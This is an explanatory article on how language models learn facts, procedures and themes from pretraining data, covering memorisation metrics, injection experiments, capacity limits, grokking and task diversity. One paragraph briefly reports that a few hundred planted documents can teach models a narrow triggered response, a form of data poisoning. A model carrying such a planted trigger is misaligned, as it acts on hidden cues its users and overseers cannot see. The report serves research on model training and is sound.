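# Whether language models learn general skills and themes from their pretraining documents

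## What it means to learn a skill from a document

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The large models behind current chatbots and coding agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers mainly by pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents, such as web pages, books, academic papers and code files. Later training is called post-training and includes practice at following instructions.

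A trained language model can do things that look quite unlike prediction, such as naming the author of a novel, solving an equation, or explaining why the birds on an island have short beaks. Most of this ability must come from its pretraining documents, but researchers disagree about how. The model might have learned general methods from them, or it might have stored so much text that it usually has a near match for a question. The pretraining objective is only to predict text, so it does not determine which of these happens.

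### One step of pretraining

Take a document with the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2". It is one of the examples with which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, show what a model could pick up from word prediction. Software first cuts the sentence into tokens. The network receives the tokens as far as "is" and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose "2" gets 0.05. The loss at this position is the negative logarithm of that number:

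loss = −log p(actual next token) = −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0

If the model had given "2" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.1. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training program then ignores whatever the model would have guessed and continues from the true text, so the next prediction starts from "The square root of 4 is 2". The program repeats this at every position and averages the losses.

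Next comes the gradient, the list of small parameter changes that would raise the loss fastest. The program computes it for all the parameters at once and takes a small step the other way:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. After the step, the network gives "2" a slightly higher probability in that context, and the program moves on to the next text.

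In practice, each training update averages over many documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a main pretraining stage that made a single pass over about 5.9 trillion tokens, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. Each update averaged over 4 million tokens (roughly 500 sequences) for the smaller model and 8 million (roughly 1,000) for the larger. The smaller model went through about 1.4 million updates. A page that occurs once in such a collection therefore directly affects the parameters in only one update, as a small part of an average that includes pages on unrelated subjects.

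The loss formula is the same for every token, whether the correct token is the "2" that answers a square root problem or the last digit of somebody's phone number.

### Facts, procedures and themes

What a model could take from its documents falls into at least three kinds, and the evidence differs for each.

A fact is a statement about a particular thing. For example, the gene PAX6 directs the development of the eye. The name PAX6 gives no hint of this, so a model cannot work it out without text that connects the gene to eyes.

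Procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do something, is common in biology too. For example, the principle of natural selection gives a way to reason about how populations change. If individuals differ in a heritable trait that affects how many offspring they leave, the favoured form becomes more common over the generations. Somebody who understands this can apply it to bacteria exposed to an antibiotic or to an invented species of beetle.

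A theme is an attitude, character or outlook that runs through many documents without being stated as a fact. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he", which does not state that professors are men. A model trained on many such sentences may still associate professors with male pronouns, and that association may then affect what it writes about other professors.

The running example from here on is a procedure from school mathematics, finding the slope of a line through two points. The slope measures how steeply the line rises:

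slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

The slope of the line through (1, 2) and (4, 11) is (11 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 9 / 3 = 3. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) includes two pretraining documents that contain the method for calculating a slope. One is a short JavaScript function that checks for a vertical line and then computes `(y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)`. The other is a multiple-choice question whose correct option is the same fraction. Neither contains actual coordinates, whereas a page of solved homework would contain coordinates but perhaps no formula.

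Facts and procedures are hard to separate cleanly. A model can store and recite the slope formula or the textbook definition of natural selection just as it would a fact. It is best to use "skill" only for a procedure that the model applies correctly to cases that don't appear in its training text.

### Two definitions of memorisation

To tell a skill from stored text, one needs to know what storage looks like, and there are two main definitions.

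The more common test of memorization is whether the model can reproduce a string, which is called extraction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) counts a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model, prompted with the k tokens that precede the string in the training data, produces exactly that string when it always picks its most probable next token. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues in *How much more extraction risk do we find* (2026), researchers usually prompt with 50 tokens and check the next 50. The paper also describes looser tests. In one of its examples, a model continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby* correctly except for an ellipsis where the target has a period. The continuation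 fails the strict test, though hardly anyone would deny that the model has the passage stored.

The opposite error, which matters more here, is to treat a training text as memorized because the model can reproduce it, when the text was simply easy to predict. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the prompt "The murder was committed by", which a model may well complete with "John Doe". Even if that exact sentence is in the training data, the model could have produced it anyway because the name is such a common placeholder. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore count a training text as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than similar texts it cannot have seen, such as encyclopedia entries written after its training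 ended.

The second definition builds the comparison in. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as the expected performance on x of models trained with it, minus the expected performance on x of models trained without it:

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]

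Here S is a random subset of the training documents, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model predicts x. For M, Zhang and colleagues use the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. E is an average over many random subsets and training runs. If models trained with x correctly predict 80% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 30%, then mem(x) is 0.5.

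Zhang and colleagues use the same 400 small models to make the estimate for every document, rather than training a new pair for each one. Each model is trained on a random quarter of the collection, so any given document is in the training set of about 100 models and missing from about 300. A notice that appears on a thousand web pages should score near zero, because the other copies make up for the missing one. Zhang and colleagues intend this result. They compare their target to what psychologists call episodic memory, the memory of a particular event, rather than semantic memory, which holds general knowledge.

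*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) treats extraction as an estimate of counterfactual memorisation that assumes the model could not have produced the string without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual string but not for a common one like "John Doe". Nobody can afford to measure counterfactual memorisation directly in a frontier model, because that would mean training the model hundreds of times.

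Both definitions measure performance on x itself, but a skill has to show up in performance on other texts. Zhang and colleagues therefore extend their definition to counterfactual influence, which keeps the subtraction but measures performance on a different text. If x is the JavaScript function and the other text is a slope problem with new numbers, the difference is close to what people mean when they say that a document helped to teach a skill. For large models, researchers approximate this difference without retraining, most often with influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one document counted slightly more in training.

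### Three questions about one skill

Whether models learn skills from documents is really three questions, and the answers can come apart.

One question is whether a single document can teach a skill. A page could do so by completing something that earlier pages had nearly put in place, though this may seem unlikely because one page adds so little to one update. Another question is whether many similar documents teach the skill together, for example a JavaScript function along with thousands of homework pages and exam questions. That could be true even if no single document made a measurable difference.

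The last is whether the result works on cases that no document contains. Slope problems offer plenty of these, since four coordinates between −999 and 999 can combine in about 16 trillion ways, more than the number of tokens in the entire *Olmo 3* collection. This is harder to settle for well-known exam problems because the training data may contain the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination.

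### Three accounts of a correct answer

Suppose a model correctly answers that the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (4, 11) is 3. It could have recalled the answer, combined rules that each cover only some cases, or applied a general procedure.

The case for taking retrieval seriously starts from the loss. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, points out that a model free to represent any function at all would minimise the pretraining loss by copying frequencies:

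p(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

Izzo calls this a fully "memorized" model of the data. So minimizing the loss doesn't require a model to do more than store the data. But the formula is defined only for contexts that occur in the training data, and for any other context it gives zero divided by zero.

A believable retrieval account needs something looser than storing whole problems. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes one candidate called "mosaic memory", in which a model patches together training texts that partly overlap. A model could solve the slope problem this way, taking 11 − 2 = 9 from one page, 4 − 1 = 3 from another and 9 / 3 = 3 from a third. It couldn't store 16 trillion slope problems, but about four million subtractions would cover every pair of coordinates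 in that range.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the patchwork account for arithmetic and calls it a "bag of heuristics". When the model computes 226 − 68, one narrow rule in the network responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Other rules respond to other patterns, such as one of the two numbers falling within certain limits. No single rule performs subtraction or stores the answer. Each has a small effect, and the model outputs 158 because enough of them raise its probability.

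On the third account the network has a general procedure. It takes the two differences and divides them, whatever the numbers are.

Ruis and colleagues describe what retrieval and a general strategy each imply about the documents behind an answer. The comparison below adds the patchwork account and extends the predictions to document removal and new cases.

| Account | Which documents matter | What removing them does | New cases |
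|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A few that contain the answer or its steps, different ones for each problem | The model loses that answer and keeps the others | Failure, unless the pieces are in storage |
| Patchwork of partial rules | Many worked examples with numbers of a similar pattern | Accuracy drops on problems of that pattern | Success where many rules overlap, errors where few apply |
| General procedure | Many that state or apply the method, with any numbers, and largely the same ones for every problem | A few make little difference; losing the whole kind hurts all slope problems | Success whether or not the numbers are familiar, apart from slips |

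Some of these predictions overlap. If a researcher removes one document and the model's performance doesn't change, the model may have a general procedure, or it may have retrieved the answer from another copy. To distinguish the two, a removal experiment has to take out near-duplicates, and preferably whole kinds of document. Success on problems with new numbers is evidence against retrieval of whole problems, but it doesn't rule out the patchwork explanation. Testing that explanation requires looking at where the model makes errors.

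One account doesn't have to explain everything a model does. For PAX6, retrieval is the only candidate. Themes fit the table badly because a tendency to make professors male has no correct answer to check. Researchers can still ask which documents the tendency came from and whether it extends to professors the model has never read about. A model might even combine retrieval with a general procedure in a single slope problem, using the procedure to set up the fraction and then recalling that 9 / 3 = 3.

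## What one document changes in a model

A page that occurs once in pretraining changes a model too little for anyone to detect the change by examining the finished model. To detect such a change, researchers insert their own documents at a known point in training and test the model before and after.

### A jump, then a fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for these experiments in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*. They continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3, on the original data, but added 120 short passages about things that don't exist, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. No other text mentions that government, so the model could only have learned about it from the inserted passage. After every update, they gave the model unfinished sentences and recorded the log-probability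 of the right ending (the loss with its sign reversed). Some sentences came word for word from the passage, some paraphrased it, and some had an ending that follows only from several of its statements together.

The log-probability jumped within a few updates of the model's training on a passage, then sank as training moved on to other text. Copied sentences gained most, and sentences that combined several statements gained least. The fade was fast at first and then slower. If R is the share of the gain that remains t updates after the peak, it roughly followed

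R(t₂) = R(t₁) − a × log(t₂ / t₁)

where the constant a measures how fast the model forgets. By this formula the model loses as much between the 10th and the 100th update after the peak as between the 100th and the 1,000th.

Chang and colleagues also showed the model some passages ten times, 100 updates apart, either as identical copies or in a new wording each time. Identical copies gave bigger jumps, even on test sentences that paraphrased the passage, but the model forgot them faster. Midway through pretraining, a was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with paraphrases for test sentences copied from the passage. By the end of the 2,000-update run, the two groups were at about the same level.

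A model with 7 billion parameters learned more from each exposure to a passage than one with 1 billion. But a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from a passage than one trained on 170 billion, so more training does not seem to make a model better at picking up facts from what it is trained on. Chang and colleagues suggest that extra data helps because it contains more facts and repeats them more often.

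How often a fact appears matters because the gain from each mention fades. Gains add up only if the next mention comes before the previous gain is gone. With longer gaps, the model starts over each time, and no amount of training enables it to state the fact. Chang and colleagues call the longest workable gap the learnability threshold. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained for 1.4 million updates, so a fact with 14,000 mentions would come up every 100 updates on average, as in the experiment, and a fact with 14 mentions every 100,000.

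However, the threshold is extrapolated from a short run and is probably not sharp. *LMEnt* (2025), which counts how often a training collection mentions each fact, reports that models learned 8% of facts with ten mentions or fewer and forgot 5.2% of those with more than a thousand. Reliable recall seems to require many mentions. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), small models were pretrained on data that included invented facts, and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

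### Real documents, seen once

Documents about invented governments of Mars are unusual training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted mostly real documents instead. They reran the final stage of training (50 billion tokens) of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters. Apart from the insertions, they used the same starting point and the same data in the same order as the official run, so the official run shows what the model would have been like without the inserted documents. They sorted arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts into pairs of similar length and difficulty, then inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random.

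Across 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, one exposure to the inserted document lowered its loss by 0.0221 per token relative to the partner that was not inserted, making each token about 2% more probable on average. The effect is real, since the difference favored the inserted document in 85% of pairs, but it is tiny. It roughly triples the chance that the model reproduces a 50-token passage word for word, though a chance that started at one in a quadrillion would still be negligible.

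The gain again jumped and then faded. Documents inserted early in the stage showed a gain of 0.084 at the first measurement and kept about a fifth of it to the end, while documents inserted late gained 0.022 and kept about four fifths. The final gain was roughly 0.018 in both cases. The learning rate fell to zero over this stage, so late documents caused smaller updates, but less training followed to overwrite them. The similarity in final gains depends on the learning-rate schedule. *Hubble* (2025) found that models retained inserted texts less well when the texts appeared only early in training than when they appeared late.

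The effect of a document grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Two copies of an arXiv paper lowered its loss by 0.040 per token. Thirty-two copies lowered it by 0.73, which makes each token about twice as probable on average. After post-training, 89% of the effect of a single exposure remained.

Training on some arXiv papers also lowered the model's loss on arXiv papers left out of the run, by 0.042 per token. Including a paper lowered the loss on it by only a further 0.023, so nearly two thirds of the improvement on an included paper came from the other arXiv papers. Banaei and colleagues can't fully separate the 0.042 drop from random differences between the two runs, and it may largely reflect the layout and phrasing that such papers share rather than general skills.

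### Why a stored fact may be unusable

A lower loss on a page doesn't mean the model can use what the page says. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models* that this gap can be wide. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies, then trained it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

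With one biography per person, the model could continue nearly every biography correctly and yet answered only 9.7% of the questions. A larger model that went over the biographies 1,350 times failed as well. What helped was variety:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
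| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, random orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the model, fed it biographies and trained a simple classifier to predict the person's employer from the network's internal state at various points in the text. When the model had seen one biography per person in training, the classifier was about 2% accurate until just before the employer's name, where it reached nearly 100%. The model had connected Meta Platforms with everything before it in Anya's biography, including her birth date, city, university and major, rather than with her name alone. A question containing only her name therefore didn't give the model what it needed to recall her employer. When the model had seen five shuffled wordings of each biography, the classifier could predict the employer straight after the name. Only the name came first in every version,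 so the model had to connect each fact to it.

A model can still learn usable facts from a single wording, depending on its other training documents. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining instead of saving them for later, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography each. Accuracy also rose for people with just one biography when some of the other people had several. The way a model stores a document therefore depends on the other documents it was trained on. Linking facts to a person's name is itself a general skill, which the model learned from many documents.

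These biographies are more uniform than web text, but work on more natural text gives similar results. Banaei and colleagues trained a model on the source code of some arXiv papers and measured the effect on text taken from the PDFs of the same papers. Only about a third of the gain carried over, though the estimate is rough. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned twenty invented facts one after another by fine-tuning (further training on a small collection). Afterwards, it correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen facts if it had trained on repeated statements of each, and 36.8% if it had trained on varied examples.

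Varied text may help a model learn a fact even without restating it. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compares ways of teaching OLMo 2 7B the same material and reports that adding surrounding knowledge helped about as much as adding paraphrases. Some of the surrounding text also contained the tested phrases, so the result doesn't cleanly show learning from indirect evidence. Textbook-style rewrites did best on questions that required an inference.

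### The reversal curse

A model trained on many paraphrases of a fact may still be able to recall it in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities. In 30 of the facts, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". In another 30, the name came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. For the description-first facts, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For the name-first facts, it gave the right description 50% of the time when prompted with the name, but the right name 0% of the time when prompted with the description. With those description prompts, it gave the right name no higher probability than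 a random name from the training set.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This test is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and presumably far more pages name Cruise before his mother than the other way around. Influence functions applied to pretraining show the same sensitivity to word order.

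The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, but not when they had seen it only in training. Each training step raises the probability of the tokens in the order in which they occur, without deriving what else follows from the sentence. A model can therefore have a skill and store a fact without applying the skill to the fact.

Later work has qualified this result but not overturned it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved reversed recall by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) found that fine-tuned models can manage reversals when the facts belong to a larger structure of knowledge (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*). But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internals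 of models that had overcome the curse through other changes to training, and found little sign of a single fact that could be read both ways; the models seemed to store each direction separately (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*).

### How much text fits in a model

Whatever a page leaves behind has to share a limited space. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training small models on random tokens. Random data contain no patterns, so the only way to predict them is to store them:

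bits stored = bits needed to write down the data − bits needed when the model helps to predict them

A sequence of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. If the model predicts every token with certainty, it has stored all 704 bits. With more sequences, the total number of bits stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 per parameter.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its ceiling would be

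8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

The training text takes up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times what the model can store. Its 15 trillion tokens make about 29 billion documents of 512 tokens each, so the model has room for roughly one bit per document.

Raw file size overstates the problem a little, because a model doesn't have to store the parts of English text it can predict. If the rest of ordinary text takes 3 bits per token, the model could store 9.6 billion tokens exactly by using all its parameters for storage. That is about one in 1,600 of its training tokens.

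The figure of 3.6 bits depends on the set-up. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measures a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for facts the model has seen 1,000 times each, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures about 0.8 with a different kind of random data. Even if the figure were ten times higher, the model could keep only a small fraction of its training text.

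Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text. The models stored individual sequences until they were nearly full, and began to improve on text they hadn't seen only when the data exceeded their capacity. One explanation is that a full model has to use the same parameters for what many documents have in common. With enough data and no duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so good prediction accounted for every apparent extraction. Predicting new text better is a much smaller achievement than solving slope problems, but it is what one would expect if the models were replacing stored pages with methods that many pages share.

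### Books that models keep whole

The capacity calculation limits how much a model can store of the average document, but a model can still keep a few documents complete and almost nothing of the rest, and some models do roughly that. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with downloadable parameters on 200 books. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% on each token. On a novel published after the models' training, no passage apart from boilerplate and popular quotations reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

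Most models had stored little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest exception, had stored only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, the collection that contained the test books, but its extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it had stored all of *1984*. Cooper and colleagues got the model to write out a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D". They could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel in the same collection.

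This difference is more likely to come from repetition, as the injection experiments would suggest, than from lack of space. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters could store 252 billion bits. A novel of 100,000 tokens needs 300,000 bits at 3 bits per token, so all of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would fit in about a quarter of that space. As for repetition, people quote, excerpt and repost *Harry Potter* all over the web. Several models from different companies had also stored the same famous lines from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and Cooper and colleagues found many copies of those lines online. But repetition isn't the only factor, because models of similar size from different developers stored very different amounts of the same popular book.

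### When storing rare cases pays

It would be easy to conclude that storage is a fault that better training should remove. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that for some data it is unavoidable. Suppose a model learns from a million questions, and 200,000 of them concern a subject that no other question touches. Each such subject is rare, say one question in two million. But together the 200,000 subjects account for a tenth of all future questions:

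200,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 0.1

A learner that ignores one-off cases will get most of that tenth wrong. It can't store only the useful ones, because it can't tell which will come up again. To get the best possible accuracy, it has to store them all, including some errors and oddities.

Feldman's argument applies only when the answer can't be worked out from other cases. It covers facts like the role of PAX6 and exceptions such as irregular verbs, and it might cover a procedure that only one page describes. It doesn't cover the slope of a line through two particular points, however rare the points, because a learner who knows the formula can forget the example and still get the answer. Even for facts, the learner needs to store only the answer, which is much less than the page. The argument is also about what an accurate learner would need to do, and language models often fall short of that.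 They do poorly on obscure facts partly because what they learn from a single exposure fades.

A small number of documents can still have a strong effect if they all change the model in the same way. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred planted documents can teach a narrow response to models of different sizes. Such a response links one kind of cue to one kind of output, and every planted document contains both, so the model never has to work out an output that the documents don't show. It would have to do so to calculate slopes, because each new pair of points needs its own answer.

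Memorizing the answers to some problems does not by itself help a model solve others. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) added 50 questions and their answers from each of five standard tests to the training text, and altered the loss so that models would fit that text more tightly. A tighter fit raised accuracy on the 50 added questions from each test but hardly changed it on the other 950 from the same test.

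## How many documents add up to one skill

Memorised answers hardly help a model with other questions, so its ability to answer those must come from something else, most likely what many documents have in common.

### How small shared effects add up

Take a million different web pages about slopes. Each page's gradient has a part that it shares with the others, because they all use the same formula, and a part of its own, which comes from its particular numbers and wording. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the shared part has size 0.01 and always points the same way, while each page's own part has size 1 and points in a random direction. After n pages, the totals are roughly

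shared parts: 0.01 × n

pages' own parts: √n

The second total grows more slowly because steps in random directions partly cancel.

| Pages | Shared parts | Pages' own parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

After one page, the part of the update specific to that page is a hundred times larger than the part shared with other pages, so anyone examining that update would see almost nothing but storage of the page. After a million pages, the shared part is ten times larger. Each page has contributed to the skill, though no single page made a measurable difference.

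Copies of one page add up differently from varied documents. If the model trains on the same page 10,000 times, the part specific to that page points the same way each time and adds up to 10,000, while the shared part adds up to 100. More copies don't change that ratio, so in this picture a model needs varied documents to learn a skill.

The illustration leaves out a lot. Gradients change during training, and their shared part shrinks towards zero once the model predicts slope calculations well. Real pages also share content unrelated to slopes, such as menus and stock phrases, which the model learns in the same way.

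Statistical theory gives a related result. Gan and colleagues quote a bound by Zakerinia and co-workers for a model that learns n tasks from m examples each. With probability 1 − δ, its average error on new examples exceeds its error on the training examples by at most

√( (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2mn) )

where L is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions to all the tasks together. Suppose there are 100 tasks with 1,000 examples each, and δ is 0.05. If every solution takes 1,000 bits of its own, L is 100,000 and the bound is 0.59, which guarantees very little. If the solutions have 1,000 bits in common and differ in only 10 bits each, L is 2,000 and the bound falls to 0.08. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can still generalise well if it finds the short description. The bound doesn't tell us whether training will find it.

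### Grokking

The clearest cases of a network learning a rule come from small networks trained on arithmetic tables. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, without its digits. Power and colleagues trained it on half of the table, about 4,700 equations, and tested it on the other half.

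The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 updates. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 updates, then reached near-perfect accuracy by about a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump grokking. The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. They also trained the network on a table that combined rearrangements of five objects. When the training data was down to 25–30% of that table, removing another percentage point increased the number of updates needed to generalise by 40–50%.

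Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Theirs added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It placed each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then added the two angles using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

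Finally, the network gave every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest. With a single value of w, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network added up the scores from five values of w, and only the right answer scored highly on all five.

This procedure is general because it works for every pair, including the 70% the network never trained on. Nanda and colleagues checked it by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting the part for any one of the five values raised the loss sharply, but deleting everything except those five parts lowered the loss by 70%.

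The jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual process. For the first 1,400 passes over the training pairs, the network stored answers. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually switched to the circle method on the training pairs, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed most of the learning. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only when the network lost its stored answers, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

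Nanda and colleagues point to weight decay to explain why a network gives up stored answers that already work perfectly. Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. Storing thousands of answers takes larger parameters than the circle method does, so weight decay favours the method. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. Weight decay can't be the only such pressure, because Power and colleagues switched it off for their million-update run. They suspect that the noise from training on small batches also helps.

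On this account, storing examples takes more of a network's resources with each one added, but a rule doesn't, so above some critical amount of data the rule should be more efficient. Varma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if trained further on too little data. Experiments confirmed the prediction, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks. Researchers still disagree about the deeper cause of grokking. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Grokking*, trace it to a spontaneous simplification of the network's internal structure, while *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) attributes it to the cause named in its title.

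A network can fail to learn a rule in training even when it could represent that rule. Power and colleagues trained a network on 95% of the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, but it memorised those entries and never learned the rule. Yet *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) describes networks, constructed from known solutions, that handle any polynomial of this kind, including those that earlier work considered unlearnable.

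These networks went over the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas Olmo 3's main pretraining stage made a single pass. Power's and Nanda's groups also both found that the delay disappeared when the network had plenty of data. It would therefore be a mistake to picture a large language model grokking slopes in this way.

### Rules before memories

With other data, the order can even reverse. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language of 250 words in five groups. Any of the 50 words in group M could come before any of the 50 in group N, and groups P and Q worked the same way. Each of the 5,000 possible pairs occurred exactly once in the data. They held out a tenth of the data as the test set, so a model that only stored pairs would have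 no basis for predicting the test pairs.

Wang and colleagues trained a mid-sized model for 500,000 updates, repeating the same sentences. After about 1,000 updates, the model gave nearly all its probability to the right group, even on test pairs. That probability then fell as training continued, and it fell by more in a larger model. The models first learned the rule, then partly lost it as they memorised particular sentences.

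A further experiment measured both memorization and rule-learning in bits saved per sentence, compared with guessing at random. In a language of six-word sentences, a model that knew the grammar perfectly but remembered no particular sentence would save 14.5 bits, so any saving beyond that has to come from memory. At first, savings on familiar and new sentences rose together towards 14.5 bits. Later, the larger models exceeded 14.5 bits on familiar sentences and got worse on new ones, while the smallest model stayed close to it on both.

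This conflicts with the finding by Morris and colleagues that models store individual sequences until their capacity is nearly full and only then improve on new text. The difference may be partly due to the kind of rule being learned. Simple counts of neighbouring words reveal which group follows which, so nearly every sentence pushes the model the same way from the start, but such counts don't give the answer in modular arithmetic.

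### Varied documents or only more of them

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, separated variety from quantity. They pretrained transformers on sequences that each worked like a short document about one hidden rule. The rule was a list of eight weights, and the sequence gave up to 16 example points that followed it, with some noise:

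y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

At each point, the model had to predict y from the earlier points in the sequence. This resembles the slope problem, but with eight slopes to find at once.

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different rules in the pretraining data but kept the total at 128 million sequences. They then compared the transformer with two ideal strategies. One is a lookup, which keeps a list of all the rules in the training data and averages them according to how well each fits the points so far. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the weights from the points alone:

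w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X and y hold the points so far, σ² is the amount of noise and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression works for any rule, including rules that weren't in the pretraining data. But the lookup gives the lowest possible loss on that data, so a model that only minimised its loss would learn the lookup.

With up to about 64 rules, the transformer behaved like the lookup, predicting well for rules it was trained on and badly for new ones. As the number of rules rose, it behaved more like ridge regression, and at 32,768 rules it did as well as ridge regression on new rules. By then its training loss was higher than the lookup's would have been.

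With 1,024 to 16,384 rules, adding more sequences per rule made the transformer more like the lookup and worse on new rules. With 32,768 or more rules, it made the transformer better on new rules. So more text about the same cases helped teach the general method only when there were already enough different cases, and otherwise hindered it.

When Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller model four times as long, its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, which suggests that the threshold wasn't simply a result of unfinished training. It was well below the larger model's threshold, presumably because a smaller model has less room to memorize a list of rules and has to stop relying on one when there are fewer of them. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reports the same pattern for image generators, which went from copying training images to producing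 new ones as the training set grew. Larger models needed more images before they switched. Harder problems also needed more variety, but the threshold only roughly doubled with each step from 8 weights to 16 and then 32, even though the space of possible rules grows exponentially.

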